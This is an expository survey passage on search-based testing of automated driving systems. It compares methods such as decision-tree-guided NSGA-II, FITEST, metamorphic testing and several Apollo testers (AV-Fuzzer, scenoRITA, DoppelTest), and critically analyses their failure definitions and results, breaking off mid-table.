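### Searching for conditions instead of single crashes

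When a search returns a few hundred crashes, an engineer has to work out what they have in common. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) designed a search that does part of this work. Working with IEE, a company in Luxembourg, they tested an emergency braking system. The system's sensor detects an object and calculates the time to a collision, its camera component determines whether the object is a pedestrian, and its controller applies the brakes.

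Nine values define each scenario, in which one car and one pedestrian each move in a straight line. Four describe the surroundings: rain or snow, fog, visibility and the shape of the road. The other five are the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two coordinates. The surroundings alone allow 11,242 combinations, and one simulation takes 1.2 minutes on average.

A scenario counts as critical if it meets three conditions, with thresholds from the system's specification:

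- The pedestrian comes within 50 cm of the car's field of view.
- The system is more than 50% certain that it has detected a pedestrian.
- The car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

NSGA-II uses the same three quantities as objectives in a Pareto search for a small distance, high certainty and a high impact speed. The impact-speed score is −1 for every run without a collision, so only the other two objectives can guide the search towards the first crash.

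This definition leaves out some serious accidents. A scenario doesn't count as critical if the camera never recognises the pedestrian, even if the car hits them at 60 km/h. An impact at 28 km/h doesn't count either. Excluding undetected pedestrians makes sense for engineers who want to know why the car crashed despite detecting someone, but the number of critical scenarios doesn't measure how many situations were dangerous.

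The search starts with 100 varied scenarios and runs NSGA-II for five generations. It then labels every scenario so far as critical or not and fits a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the scenarios on one variable at a time. Any final branch with more than 50% critical scenarios becomes a critical region. The search runs NSGA-II for another five generations inside each region, starting from the scenarios already there, and then fits a new tree to all the results. Fitting the trees requires no extra simulations because it uses the ones NSGA-II has already run.

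One early tree covered 1,200 scenarios, of which 21% were critical. It split first on road shape. Only 2% of scenarios were critical on straight roads, ramps and the sharpest curves, compared with 41% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres. Among the scenarios on those wider curves, later splits isolated pedestrians moving at 7.2 km/h or more, and then a range of walking directions. This left 230 scenarios, of which 69% were critical. A later tree, fitted to 3,367 scenarios, identified three much narrower dangerous regions.

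Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared this method with plain NSGA-II, giving each 15 runs of 24 hours:

| Search | Distinct scenarios | Critical scenarios | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 708 | 411 | 58% |
| NSGA-II with decision trees | 1,045 | 731 | 70% |

The tree-guided search found 78% more critical scenarios in the same time. Part of the gain came from running more generations, 30 on average against 22, because the populations inside the regions were smaller. Two scenarios count as distinct if they differ clearly in just one variable, so 731 critical scenarios could include many versions of the same accident.

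The regions shrank on average from 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last. The share of critical scenarios that the tree classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. That share was measured on the scenarios used to build the tree rather than new ones, and the search had collected most of them inside regions selected by earlier trees. The final regions therefore describe well where the search found failures, but they are weaker evidence that the remaining 96.5% of the space is safe, because the search mostly stopped testing scenarios there.

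Three senior engineers at IEE, two of whom had no part in the project, examined the regions from one tree. In two of the regions, the car drives faster than about 36 km/h around a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 metres while a pedestrian crosses from a particular part of the roadside. The engineers found this plausible because on a curve the pedestrian enters the camera's view late. They suggested a camera with a wider view, a second camera, or a warning to drivers to slow down. The speed condition is less informative because a scenario counts only if the car hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h, so slow cars could never have appeared in a critical region.

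The trees also exposed a mistake in the labels. In early results, curved roads did not appear as critical at all, which the team noticed only because they had expected them to. An error in the system's time-to-collision output had caused some scenarios with real collisions to be labelled "non-critical". A list of individual crashes would probably not have revealed this, because every crash on the list would have been genuine.

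Decision trees can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes, such as "pedestrian faster than 7.2 km/h". *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) replaces the tree with a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw slanted or curved boundaries, and tests it on automated valet parking. These boundaries may fit the failures more closely, but engineers can't read them as a short list of conditions, as they can with a tree. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose trees mainly for that readability.

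### Conflicts between functions

A car's assistance functions can each work correctly alone but fail in combination. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018), a second study with IEE, tested a system called SafeDrive with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. Cruise control might send a command to accelerate just as pedestrian protection sends one to brake. An integration component receives all the commands and selects which to send to the brake, throttle and steering. IEE's engineers had written two sets of rules for resolving conflicts, so the researchers had two versions of the system to test.

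The scenarios vary the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, along with the pedestrian's direction, the position of a traffic sign and the density of fog. SafeDrive has five safety requirements: avoid pedestrians, avoid other cars, stop at stop signs, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance. The researchers set lenient thresholds for some requirements so that a violation would be beyond dispute. For example, speeding counts only at 10 km/h or more above the limit.

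Their search algorithm, FITEST, has a separate objective for every pairing of a requirement with a branch in the integration component's code, meaning one of the paths the program can take at a decision. Each objective combines three distances in stages. The algorithm first converts every distance x to x/(x + 1), which puts metres, speeds and braking forces on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better:

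| Score | What the test has achieved |
|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 3 | It has not yet reached the chosen branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the integration component has not made the responsible function's command less safe |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The component has made the command less safe, but the car still meets the requirement |
| 0 | The car has broken the requirement as well |

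The middle stage is new. Suppose pedestrian protection commands 80% braking. If the integration component commands 40%, it has unsafely overridden the function, so the test moves on to the last stage. If it commands 90%, this is more than requested, and the difference of 10 is converted to 10/11 and added to 1, for a score of about 1.91. In the last stage, a car 3 metres from the pedestrian scores 0.75 and one at 1 metre scores 0.5. FITEST computes the score at every moment of the run and keeps the lowest.

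However, the printed formula also gives a zero for the middle stage when the integration component passes on the function's command unchanged, even though there is no override. A separate oracle prevents this from producing false failures. For each violation, it reruns the scenario with only the responsible function switched on, and counts an interaction failure only if the violation disappears. For example, if the vehicle still hits the pedestrian with only pedestrian protection on, the fault lies in that function and the test doesn't count as an interaction failure.

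Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST with the full score and with two simpler ones. The coverage score only rewarded reaching each branch, and the failure score rewarded reaching the branch and breaking the requirement. These are the average numbers of interaction failures after 12 hours, over 20 runs each:

| Score | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Coverage and failure | 2.1 | 2.8 |
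| Coverage, unsafe override and failure | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every run, whichever score it used, covered all the branches of the integration component. Executing the faulty code was therefore not enough to expose the faults, which appeared only when particular traffic was present at the same moment.

The coverage score was at a disadvantage because FITEST keeps at most one test per objective, and the coverage score has one objective per branch while the other two scores have five. The full and failure scores have the same number of objectives, so comparing them is fairer. That comparison also suggests why the override stage helped. With the failure score, a crash caused by a fault in pedestrian protection alone satisfies the objective, so FITEST drops the objective and stops looking for a conflict that would break the same requirement on the same branch. The oracle later rejects that crash, and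 FITEST has no other test to replace it. With the full score, far fewer such crashes should satisfy the objective.

The full score finds more than twice as many interaction failures, but this may not hold for failures of every kind, because the count excludes other faults that the failure score may well have found. The researchers showed four randomly chosen failures to IEE's engineers, who confirmed that all four came from interactions. The engineers had not known about any of them and could identify rule changes that would prevent them. This is stronger evidence than most studies of this kind offer, but it covers only four cases.

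### Why a Pareto search leaves failures out

FITEST tries to satisfy each objective separately rather than find compromises between them. NSGA-II looks for the best compromises, which together form the Pareto front. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that this makes NSGA-II a poor way to find the full range of a system's failures.

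The main example is an industrial valet parking system that drives a car to a free space while a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts to walk. Its two objectives are how close the car comes to the pedestrian and how fast the car is moving at that moment. A test fails if both cross a threshold.

On a graph of closeness against speed, the failures fill an area. The Pareto front is only its outer edge, because for any test further inside, another test is both closer and faster. Suppose the car passes 50 cm from a slow pedestrian at 2 m/s in one test, and 40 cm from a running pedestrian at 2.2 m/s in another. Both are failures and may have different causes, but the second is closer and faster, so NSGA-II favours it and tends to discard the first.

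Sorokin and colleagues assume that with m objectives, the region of failures has m dimensions, while the front has at most m − 1. The scenarios on the front likewise form a set with fewer dimensions than the set of all failing scenarios, so a search along the front can't cover all the failures, however long it runs.

The argument is sound for a search that returns only its front, but it doesn't by itself show that random search does better. Any finite list of tests, including a random one, is a set of isolated points and has dimension zero. NSGA-II also runs many tests on the way to the front, and a tester can keep every failure among them. In practice, the comparison depends on how those tests spread out, which only an experiment can show.

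Sorokin and colleagues counted every failure from every generation. To locate the failures, they first simulated a grid of 25 values for each of the three inputs, or 15,625 scenarios. They then measured the distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure a search had found, and averaged these distances. A low average means the search left no large part of the failure region unvisited.

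Each search had 2,000 simulations. Besides plain NSGA-II, they tested a version with an extra objective for being different from earlier tests, which also replaced some of the population with random scenarios. OMOPSO is another Pareto method, which moves a swarm of candidates through the input space. The table gives the failures from one run of each search and the average distance over ten runs, for the loosest and the strictest of three failure definitions:

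| Search | Failures, loose | Distance, loose | Failures, strict | Distance, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 111 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with diversity | 137 | 0.153 | 69 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 5 | 0.451 |
| Random | 89 | 0.073 | 10 | 0.272 |

With the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89, but NSGA-II covered less of the region. A tester who compared only the counts would therefore choose the search with less coverage. NSGA-II's failures sat close together, while those from random search were scattered. On average, a known failure was three times as far from the nearest one NSGA-II found as from the nearest one random search found.

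The second system was a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. The search bent the strokes of a handwritten 5 to make the network confidently mistake it for another digit. Random search again covered the failures better than NSGA-II under all three definitions. This is a weaker test of the argument, partly because one of NSGA-II's two objectives was to make the digit dimmer, which had no direct bearing on failure. The oracle used only the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Failures also made up between 18% and 27% of the grid, which is common enough for random search to find them easily.

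Adding diversity closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random search, on average over both systems, but never reversed it. Sorokin and colleagues cite one earlier study in which genetic search produced more varied tests than random search, and another in which it produced less varied ones. Neither study had a map of the actual failures to compare the tests with.

The advantage of random search depends on failures being fairly common. Under the loose definition, 3.6% of the valet parking grid failed. Under the strict one, 0.4% did, and the difference between NSGA-II and random search was no longer statistically significant. If only one scenario in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would have about a 2% chance of finding any failure. Breaking the transmission's speed limit was a rare failure of this kind, and random search never found it. Valet parking also had only three inputs,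 and 2,000 random points would be spread far more thinly over the nine inputs of the emergency braking study.

Sorokin and colleagues don't recommend giving up Pareto search. They found that it reached a first failure sooner than random search, after an average of 3.4 iterations against 10 under the strict definition and 1.5 against 5 under the loose one. The average of 5 is hard to reconcile with the 89 failures in 2,000 random tests. At that rate, a failure should turn up about every 22 tests, which is within the first iteration if an iteration is 40 simulations, as it is for NSGA-II.

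These results also change how to read the decision-tree study, which had no grid of known failures. Its 731 critical scenarios show that the search was productive, but the study couldn't measure how much of the dangerous area they covered. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023), which replicated the study on an industrial system, reports that the original used two kinds of measure, the number of distinct critical scenarios and a group of standard indicators of Pareto-front quality. Those indicators describe how good and how varied the scores are, but two scenarios with very different scores can still be nearly the same traffic situation.

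*TESTNAV* (2026), the nearest thing to a reply to Sorokin and colleagues, measures success differently. It searches combinations of input distortions, each at several levels of severity, for those that degrade a system's performance most while changing the input least, and it aims to recover the Pareto front itself. Where the front was broad, its Pareto search scored 0.704 on a measure of how quickly a search finds the front's members, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a local search on a single combined score. This doesn't contradict Sorokin and colleagues. The front shows a tester the mildest distortion that causes each level of damage, but finding every way a parking system can hit someone requires searching the area behind it.

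### Scores that compare two runs

All of these scores rest on an absolute rule, such as a minimum distance or a maximum speed, but nobody has written such rules for much of driving. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that brakes abruptly although the vehicle ahead is far away. The car hits nothing and breaks no safety rule, but it makes passengers uncomfortable and might cause the car behind to run into it. It's also hard to specify exactly what a car approaching a traffic light at high speed should do when the light turns yellow, because that depends on the weather and nearby vehicles.

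CoCoMEGA uses metamorphic testing. The tester writes rules, called metamorphic relations, for how the car's behaviour should change, or stay the same, when a scenario changes in a certain way, without having to specify the correct behaviour in each scenario. One relation might be that the car slows down when fog reduces visibility, and another that its steering stays the same when only the weather changes. CoCoMEGA runs the original and altered scenarios and computes how far the pair departs from the relation. Any value above zero is a violation, and larger values count as more severe, so the same number serves as both oracle and fitness function.

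A test therefore has two parts, a scenario and a change to it. CoCoMEGA searches for both with cooperative co-evolution. It evolves a separate population for each part and scores each member by how well it works with members of the other population, because a crossing with a pedestrian may reveal a problem in fog but not in rain. Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested the method on Interfuser, a driving system built on neural networks, in the CARLA driving simulator. It found more severe and more varied violations than the baseline searches and explored more of the possible scenarios.

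How well such violations match danger is another matter. Here are four invented results for the relation that a car should slow down in fog, on a road where 50 km/h is the safe maximum in clear weather and 35 km/h in fog:

| Speed in clear weather | Speed in fog | Relation | Safe in fog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 50 km/h | Violated | No |
| 20 km/h | 20 km/h | Violated | Yes |
| 80 km/h | 70 km/h | Satisfied | No |
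| 45 km/h | 30 km/h | Satisfied | Yes |

The second car was already driving slowly enough for fog, so its violation is a false failure. The third car is the most dangerous of the four, but it passes because it's consistently too fast. Someone also has to decide how much a car must slow down. If a drop of 1 km/h satisfies the relation, a car could go from 50 to 49 km/h and pass. If the relation requires a drop of 15 km/h, a car that goes from 40 to 30 km/h fails despite driving safely.

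Testers still have to define failure when they use metamorphic relations. Instead of choosing a safe distance that holds across traffic situations, they judge what should matter to a driver and in which direction. This is often easier, and engineers can add relations one at a time without a complete specification. Yousefizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to write relations specific enough to detect subtle faults but general enough to apply widely. They argue that imperfect relations can still be useful and that experts can improve them over time. That argument is reasonable for a tool that suggests scenarios for engineers to examine, but it's less reassuring if a manufacturer cites a low number of violations as evidence of safety.

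CoCoMagic, a method from 2025, extends the comparison to different versions of the driving software. This is known as differential testing, and its simplest form needs no rules about driving. The tester runs the old and new software on the same scenario and rewards the search for finding differences. This suits a manufacturer that wants to know what an update has changed, but a difference can be an improvement, so someone has to decide which version behaved better. If both versions fail to detect the same pedestrian and hit them at the same speed, the difference is zero, and the search moves on to other scenarios.

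## Baidu Apollo: collisions, and collisions the car is responsible for

Detecting a collision doesn't require comparing two runs, because a simulator only has to check whether two vehicles touched. But a collision doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the driving software. If a car is waiting at a red light and another hits it from behind, the first car's software has probably done nothing wrong. Two research groups have built three evolutionary testers for Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese technology company Baidu, and the testers differ most in which collisions they count.

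Apollo works in stages. Its perception module turns camera and laser data into a list of objects, its prediction module estimates where each object will go, and its planning module chooses the car's path and speed. The three testers used different versions of Apollo and different setups:

| | AV-Fuzzer (2020) | scenoRITA (2023) | DoppelTest (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo version | 3.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
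| What Apollo receives | Simulated camera and laser data | Exact positions of all objects | Exact positions of all objects |
| Other traffic | Two cars with evolved manoeuvres | 10 to 30 cars, bicycles and pedestrians, each on its own set path | Other copies of Apollo, and pedestrians on set paths |
| Roads | A freeway and a city road | Four maps of Californian streets | One small map with two junctions |
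| Search time | 20 hours, later extended to 200 | 240 hours | 240 hours |

A higher count for one tester therefore doesn't mean it searches better. For example, only AV-Fuzzer could expose perception errors, because the other two gave Apollo the positions directly.

### Room to stop

In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, described a search that varies how two other cars drive around the ego vehicle. Its fitness function is the lowest value, over the whole run, of what they call the safety potential:

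safety potential = available distance − stopping distance

The available distance is how far the car can travel before it hits something. The stopping distance is how far it travels under the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Li and colleagues measure both four times per second, along the road and across it. A lower value of the available distance minus the stopping distance means more danger. Hauer and colleagues' remaining buffer has the same form.

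Suppose Apollo drives at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 15² / (2 × 4), or about 28 metres, to stop. With 40 metres of clear road, the safety potential is +12. If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the safety potential drops to −18 before Apollo can react. This score measures the danger but not who caused it, so it favours reckless driving by the other cars as much as mistakes by Apollo.

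A scenario lists the manoeuvres of each of the two other cars in time order. A manoeuvre can set a new target speed of up to 41 m/s, keep the car in its lane or move it to another. Mutation replaces one manoeuvre. Crossover swaps a whole car between two scenarios, so a car that cuts in sharply in one scenario can end up beside a slow car from another.

Li and colleagues added two procedures to this basic loop. One is a local fuzzer, which starts when the search finds a scenario with a low safety potential. It pauses the main search, fills a new population with copies of that scenario, and evolves them for five generations at double the mutation rate. The best result then replaces the original scenario in the main population. The reasoning is that a near miss is probably similar to a crash scenario, so a few small changes might produce a crash.

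The random restart, by contrast, moves the search away from earlier scenarios. If the score is no better than its average over the last five generations, the program generates 1,000 random scenarios, compares the paths they prescribe with those of every earlier scenario, and restarts from the ones that differ most. The comparison saves time because it requires no simulation, and one simulation takes 3.6 minutes on average.

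In ten hours on each of two roads, AV-Fuzzer found 13 violations. A tester based on reinforcement learning found 5, and random testing found 1. Each simulation takes 3.6 minutes, so 20 hours allows only about 330 of them. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs, so luck could account for part of the gap between 13 and 5.

They sorted the 13 violations into five types:

- A fast car overtakes Apollo, cuts in close and slows down, and Apollo hits it from behind.
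- Apollo plans one long curve around two slow cars, keeps to it after they speed up, and hits the one that has the right of way.
- A slow car drifts into Apollo's lane. In one case, Apollo estimated its speed as 0 m/s when it was moving at 4.56 m/s.
- The car ahead of Apollo hits a stationary car and stops dead, and Apollo can't stop in time.
- Apollo perceives two cars side by side as a single car in the next lane, and drives into the other one.

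The first type resembles a real accident in California, in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a Tesla that had overtaken it and was merging into its lane. This suggests that the search can find realistic problems, but one match gives little indication of how common they are on real roads.

### Five types after 200 hours

Li and colleagues ran the search for another 180 hours and found 46 more violations, for a total of 59. All of them belonged to the same five types, and the researchers took this as a sign that the search was saturated. Apollo 3.5 may have had only five kinds of failure on these roads, or AV-Fuzzer may have been able to find only five.

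In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the second explanation. They ran AV-Fuzzer on Apollo 7.0, on one straight road with two other cars, and compared it with their own search, which scores scenarios by the number of conflicts. A conflict occurs when Apollo and another car reach the same place within three seconds of each other, even if they never come close to touching. The search first evolves scenarios to raise this score, then takes the best one and adjusts the other cars' speeds around each conflict to try to turn it into a crash.

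They also tested MOSAT, which mutates short sequences of manoeuvres together instead of one at a time. These are the averages over three runs of 1,600 search steps:

| Search | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT | 266 | 9 |
| Conflict search | 310 | 11 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions as the conflict search but fewer than half as many types. Its collisions came in groups descended from the same parents, and all the collisions in a group were of one type. A scenario in which two cars nearly touch gets a good score and many descendants, while one with several conflicts at greater distances dies out. Sorokin and colleagues also found that a high number of failures went with poor coverage when they used NSGA-II to test automated parking.

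A plateau is weak evidence that no types remain. Around step 1,200 of one run, the conflict search found three new types in quick succession, all from the same parent scenario. Chen and colleagues also tested the second stage alone, starting from random scenarios, and found 7 types. When they replaced its targeted changes with random ones as well, they found 4. They classified the collisions by eye, from the cars' paths and actions. Another team might split or merge some types, but that is unlikely to close a gap of 5 to 11.

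### Speeding and discomfort as failures

Huai, Almanee and colleagues (2023), in *SCENORITA*, used a broader failure definition. Besides collisions, their tester scenoRITA checks four kinds of behaviour, with thresholds based partly on the standards that Apollo's developers use to grade driving:

- driving more than 8 km/h over the speed limit
- spending more than 5 seconds across two lanes while changing lane
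- accelerating at more than 4 m/s²
- braking at more than 4 m/s²

The last two are meant to catch driving that makes passengers uncomfortable or sick. Each of the five checks has its own objective in an NSGA-II search.

The encoding is also more detailed than AV-Fuzzer's. Each road user has its own list of nine values, including its start, destination, size, speed and type. Crossover can therefore create a new road user, whereas AV-Fuzzer's crossover can only move an existing car to another scenario. It can also produce impossible values, such as a pedestrian walking at 50 km/h, so the program replaces these with random values from a realistic range.

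In 20 runs of 12 hours, scenoRITA recorded 5,617 violations. A clustering program grouped those that happened in similar places and ways, which left 1,146:

| Violation | Number after grouping | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slow lane change | 565 | 49% |
| Hard braking | 240 | 21% |
| Speeding | 208 | 18% |
| Fast acceleration | 71 | 6% |
| Collision | 62 | 5% |

The total is high mainly because of the four extra checks. A tester that looked only for collisions would have reported 62 failures from the same simulations. The extra checks found real departures from the developers' standards, but a lane change that takes six seconds isn't comparable to a crash, and adding them together hides that difference.

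The checks can also conflict. Huai and colleagues describe a collision in which Apollo was driving at 8.33 m/s, 7.07 metres behind a car moving at 3.3 m/s. Apollo had predicted that the car would leave the road, so it didn't slow down. They calculate that Apollo needed to brake at 4.92 m/s² to avoid the crash, which scenoRITA would have counted as a hard-braking violation. That figure treats the other car as stationary, and because the car was moving forward, braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have been enough. But if the car had been stationary, braking hard enough to avoid the crash would have counted as a violation.

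On the one map where both tools were run, scenoRITA found 431 distinct violations and AV-Fuzzer found 7, none of which was a collision. These totals overstate scenoRITA's advantage, because AV-Fuzzer's score doesn't guide it towards uncomfortable driving and scenoRITA ran about nine times as many scenarios in the same time. It ran more because it uses Apollo's own lightweight simulation and runs several scenarios at once. Per scenario, scenoRITA found between six and seven times as many violations.

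Its scenarios crossed all 91 junctions on that map, while AV-Fuzzer's stayed on one straight lane. This wider coverage revealed that Apollo stopped on some stretches and never moved again, a problem the totals don't show. Huai and colleagues traced it to an error in the map, and Apollo's developers accepted their correction.

### The same tool, with 302 collisions or none

Huai and colleagues give AV-Fuzzer a score of zero for collisions, although its scenarios were full of them. In one 12-hour run, 190 of 570 scenarios ended in a collision. In 69 of these, another car hit Apollo from behind. In the other 121, another car changed lane recklessly. They judged that Apollo was responsible for none of the 190. (They had a different problem with AutoFuzz, another tool they ran, because the simulator itself was causing collisions.)

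Chen and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer on the same version of Apollo, also on a straight road in San Francisco, and counted 302 collisions that they considered Apollo's fault. Some of the difference may come from how each team set up the tool, but the teams disagree mainly about who caused the collisions. AV-Fuzzer produced many for both teams, in 33% of scenarios in Huai and colleagues' run and 19% of search steps in Chen and colleagues' runs.

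The oracle in scenoRITA ignores a collision if the other vehicle hits Apollo from behind or is on a lane boundary at the time. This rule is easy to automate, and it excludes cases where a car swerves into Apollo without warning. But it also excludes one of Li and colleagues' five types, in which a slow car drifts across the line for several seconds and Apollo drives into it. In a similar type from Chen and colleagues, another car drives partly over the centre line and Apollo scrapes it while passing. They count this against Apollo, but scenoRITA's oracle would ignore it whatever Apollo did.

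The rule for rear-end collisions has a similar gap. If Apollo brakes abruptly on an empty road and the car behind can't stop, the oracle doesn't count the collision. The hard-braking check would still record a violation if Apollo braked at more than 4 m/s², but only as a comfort violation.

### Apollo in every car

Deciding who caused a collision is difficult partly because the other cars drive badly. In AV-Fuzzer, they follow their list of manoeuvres whatever Apollo does. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (2023), Huai, Chen and colleagues present DoppelTest, which removes this problem by letting Apollo drive every car. If two cars collide, at least one copy of Apollo must have made a mistake, and the tester doesn't need to know which one. The researchers call these failures "bug-revealing" because a developer can fix them by changing Apollo.

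A program tracks every car's position and passes it to the other copies of Apollo as though their own sensors had detected it. Each scenario lists the cars with their routes and departure times, the pedestrians with their routes and walking speeds, and the timing of the traffic lights. Mutation can add or remove a car or pedestrian. NSGA-II then searches with four objectives:

- the smallest distance between a car and any other road user
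- the number of different decisions the cars make, such as yielding or stopping for a sign
- the number of pairs of road users whose routes cross
- the number of violations

The second and third objectives steer the search towards complicated traffic, even when nobody comes close to crashing. Four oracles check for collisions, running a red light, failing to stop at a stop sign, and failing to produce a route when one exists.

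In 240 hours, the search produced 165 scenarios with violations. Huai and colleagues replayed each one and judged that 123 revealed a bug, which they sorted into eight types:

| Type of failure | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Apollo reacts too late when another road user changes direction | 41 |
| It rolls past a stop sign without stopping completely | 33 |
| It fails to avoid a road user moving slowly into its path | 19 |
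| It predicts another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| It uses the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle and crashes when moving back | 9 |
| It drives on through a red light after stopping on the line | 5 |
| It overtakes at a junction when it should yield | 2 |
| It fails to find a route | 2 |

The collision types account for 83 of the 123. The 33 rolling stops are less serious, since Apollo had slowed to about 0.2 m/s before crossing the line. They still violate traffic law, and showing that requires much less judgement than deciding who caused a crash.

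The red-light failure happens because Apollo checks for traffic lights along a line that starts at the front of the car. When a light turns yellow late, the car may stop with its front just past the stop line. The light is then behind the start of the checking line, so Apollo ignores it and drives through the red light. The law doesn't cover every detail of where a car may be when the light changes, so Huai and colleagues asked a police officer, who confirmed that a driver would get a ticket for this.

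One of the lane-change crashes involved three cars running Apollo. A yellow car moved partly into the oncoming lane to pass a stopped green car, then halted to let an oncoming red car through. The red car treated the yellow car as an obstacle and tried to go around it, but also got stuck on the centre line. The yellow car then moved back into its own lane and hit the green car, which was by then driving at 10 m/s. Legal blame might be hard to divide among the cars, but a developer doesn't need to divide it, because all three ran the same software.

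For comparison, Huai and colleagues generated random scenarios with a single Apollo, surrounded by road users that moved at constant speed and ignored everyone else. In the same 240 hours, this baseline produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions. In 1,097 of them, another vehicle hit Apollo from behind while Apollo was waiting at a stop line or driving normally. In the remaining 12, another road user broke a traffic rule. Huai and colleagues judged Apollo responsible for none of the 1,109.

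The result clearly shows that counting collisions can mislead. It is weaker evidence for the value of evolutionary search, because the baseline differs from DoppelTest both in choosing scenarios at random and in using traffic that can't react. A baseline with random scenarios and Apollo in every car would have separated the effects of these two differences, and might also have found many bugs.

### What the responsibility rule leaves out

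The 42 collisions that Huai and colleagues discounted, a third of DoppelTest's 125, all involved pedestrians. Pedestrians are the only road users in DoppelTest that Apollo doesn't control. They walk along a set route at 0.6 to 1.3 m/s and never look or stop. In each discounted collision, a pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way, so Huai and colleagues attributed the collision to the simple pedestrian model.

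Discounting the 42 collisions makes sense for finding violations of traffic rules, but it's less convincing as a judgement about safety. The collision oracle applies only if the car is moving on contact, so the same scenario would have passed if Apollo had noticed the pedestrian approaching and stopped. A slow car can stop in very little distance, and people sometimes walk into traffic while looking at a phone. Some of the 42 may have been unavoidable, such as a pedestrian walking into the rear side of a passing car, but the rule discounts them all, whether or not Apollo could have avoided them.

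The collision oracle still flagged all 42, and the fourth objective counts every violation the oracles flag, so on that objective a pedestrian who walks into a car counts as much as a real planning error. Huai and colleagues rejected these cases only when they checked the results by hand, after the search had been rewarded for finding them.

One of the 12 unusual collisions in the random baseline shows the problem more clearly. Apollo stops at a stop sign, detects that the junction is clear and starts to cross. Another vehicle is approaching its own stop sign at a constant 10 m/s, and Apollo predicts that it will stop. When it doesn't slow down, Apollo predicts that it will drive straight on. The other vehicle instead turns right at an unrealistic speed and hits Apollo.

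Huai and colleagues conclude that the other vehicle was solely responsible, which seems right under traffic law. But a careful driver also watches whether an approaching car is slowing down. Even with firm braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it's closer than that to the stop sign and hasn't begun to brake, it will almost certainly run the sign, and waiting is safer. The paper doesn't give the distances needed to tell whether Apollo had time to notice this, and the responsibility rule doesn't take it into account.

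DoppelTest runs Apollo in every car, which also limits what the search can find. Copies of Apollo may creep past a stop sign, but none will drive through one at 10 m/s. DoppelTest can therefore show how Apollo handles mistakes made by other copies of Apollo, but not mistakes that only human drivers make. A manufacturer whose cars share the road with human drivers needs to test both.

### Avoidable collisions

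An alternative is to ask whether the car could have prevented the collision, whoever caused it. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a rule of this kind. It tests the Traffic Manager, a simple driver built into the CARLA simulator, so its numbers don't describe Apollo. Instead of an evolutionary search, it uses one language model to write scenarios for two other cars and a stronger one to give advice when progress stalls.

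They call a collision avoidable if at least one of two conditions holds at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before impact:

- The car has at least 5 metres of free space to one side.
- The clear distance ahead is greater than v² / (2a) + 1.5 metres, where v is the car's speed and a is 6.5 m/s², the hardest braking they assume.

At 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, the second condition gives 225 / 13 + 1.5, which is about 18.8 metres. If the car has 25 metres of clear road at some moment in those two seconds, the rule labels the collision avoidable.

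The formula has no reaction time. One second at 15 m/s would add 15 metres and raise the requirement to 33.8. The two-second window also has an odd effect at high speed. Suppose the car drives at constant speed towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer around it. The most clear road it can have within the window is the distance it covers in two seconds:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Clear road two seconds before impact | Label |
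|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 30.0 m | Avoidable |
| 21.5 m/s (48 mph) | 37.1 m | 43.0 m | Avoidable |
| 26.8 m/s (60 mph) | 56.7 m | 53.6 m | Unavoidable |

The third collision counts as unavoidable only because the rule covers no more than the last two seconds before impact. A driver who saw the obstacle three seconds away would have 80 metres to brake and could stop easily. In this situation, the label changes from avoidable to unavoidable at about 25 m/s, so a car's collisions can be classed as unavoidable simply because it was driving faster.

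Ghazal and colleagues tested the two higher speeds. They compared their method with ChatScene, which uses a language model to write scenarios without feedback from the results, and with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) divides the area around the ego vehicle into a grid of nine cells, with that vehicle in the middle. A scenario is a list of cells and speeds for each of the other cars, which can move only to a neighbouring cell. The fitness function combines the estimated time to a collision, the smallest distance between the cars, a safety distance and the running time of the scenario. It has no term for who causes the collision or whether the ego vehicle could avoid it.

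These are the shares of collisions that the rule labelled avoidable, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Target speed 60 mph | Target speed 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
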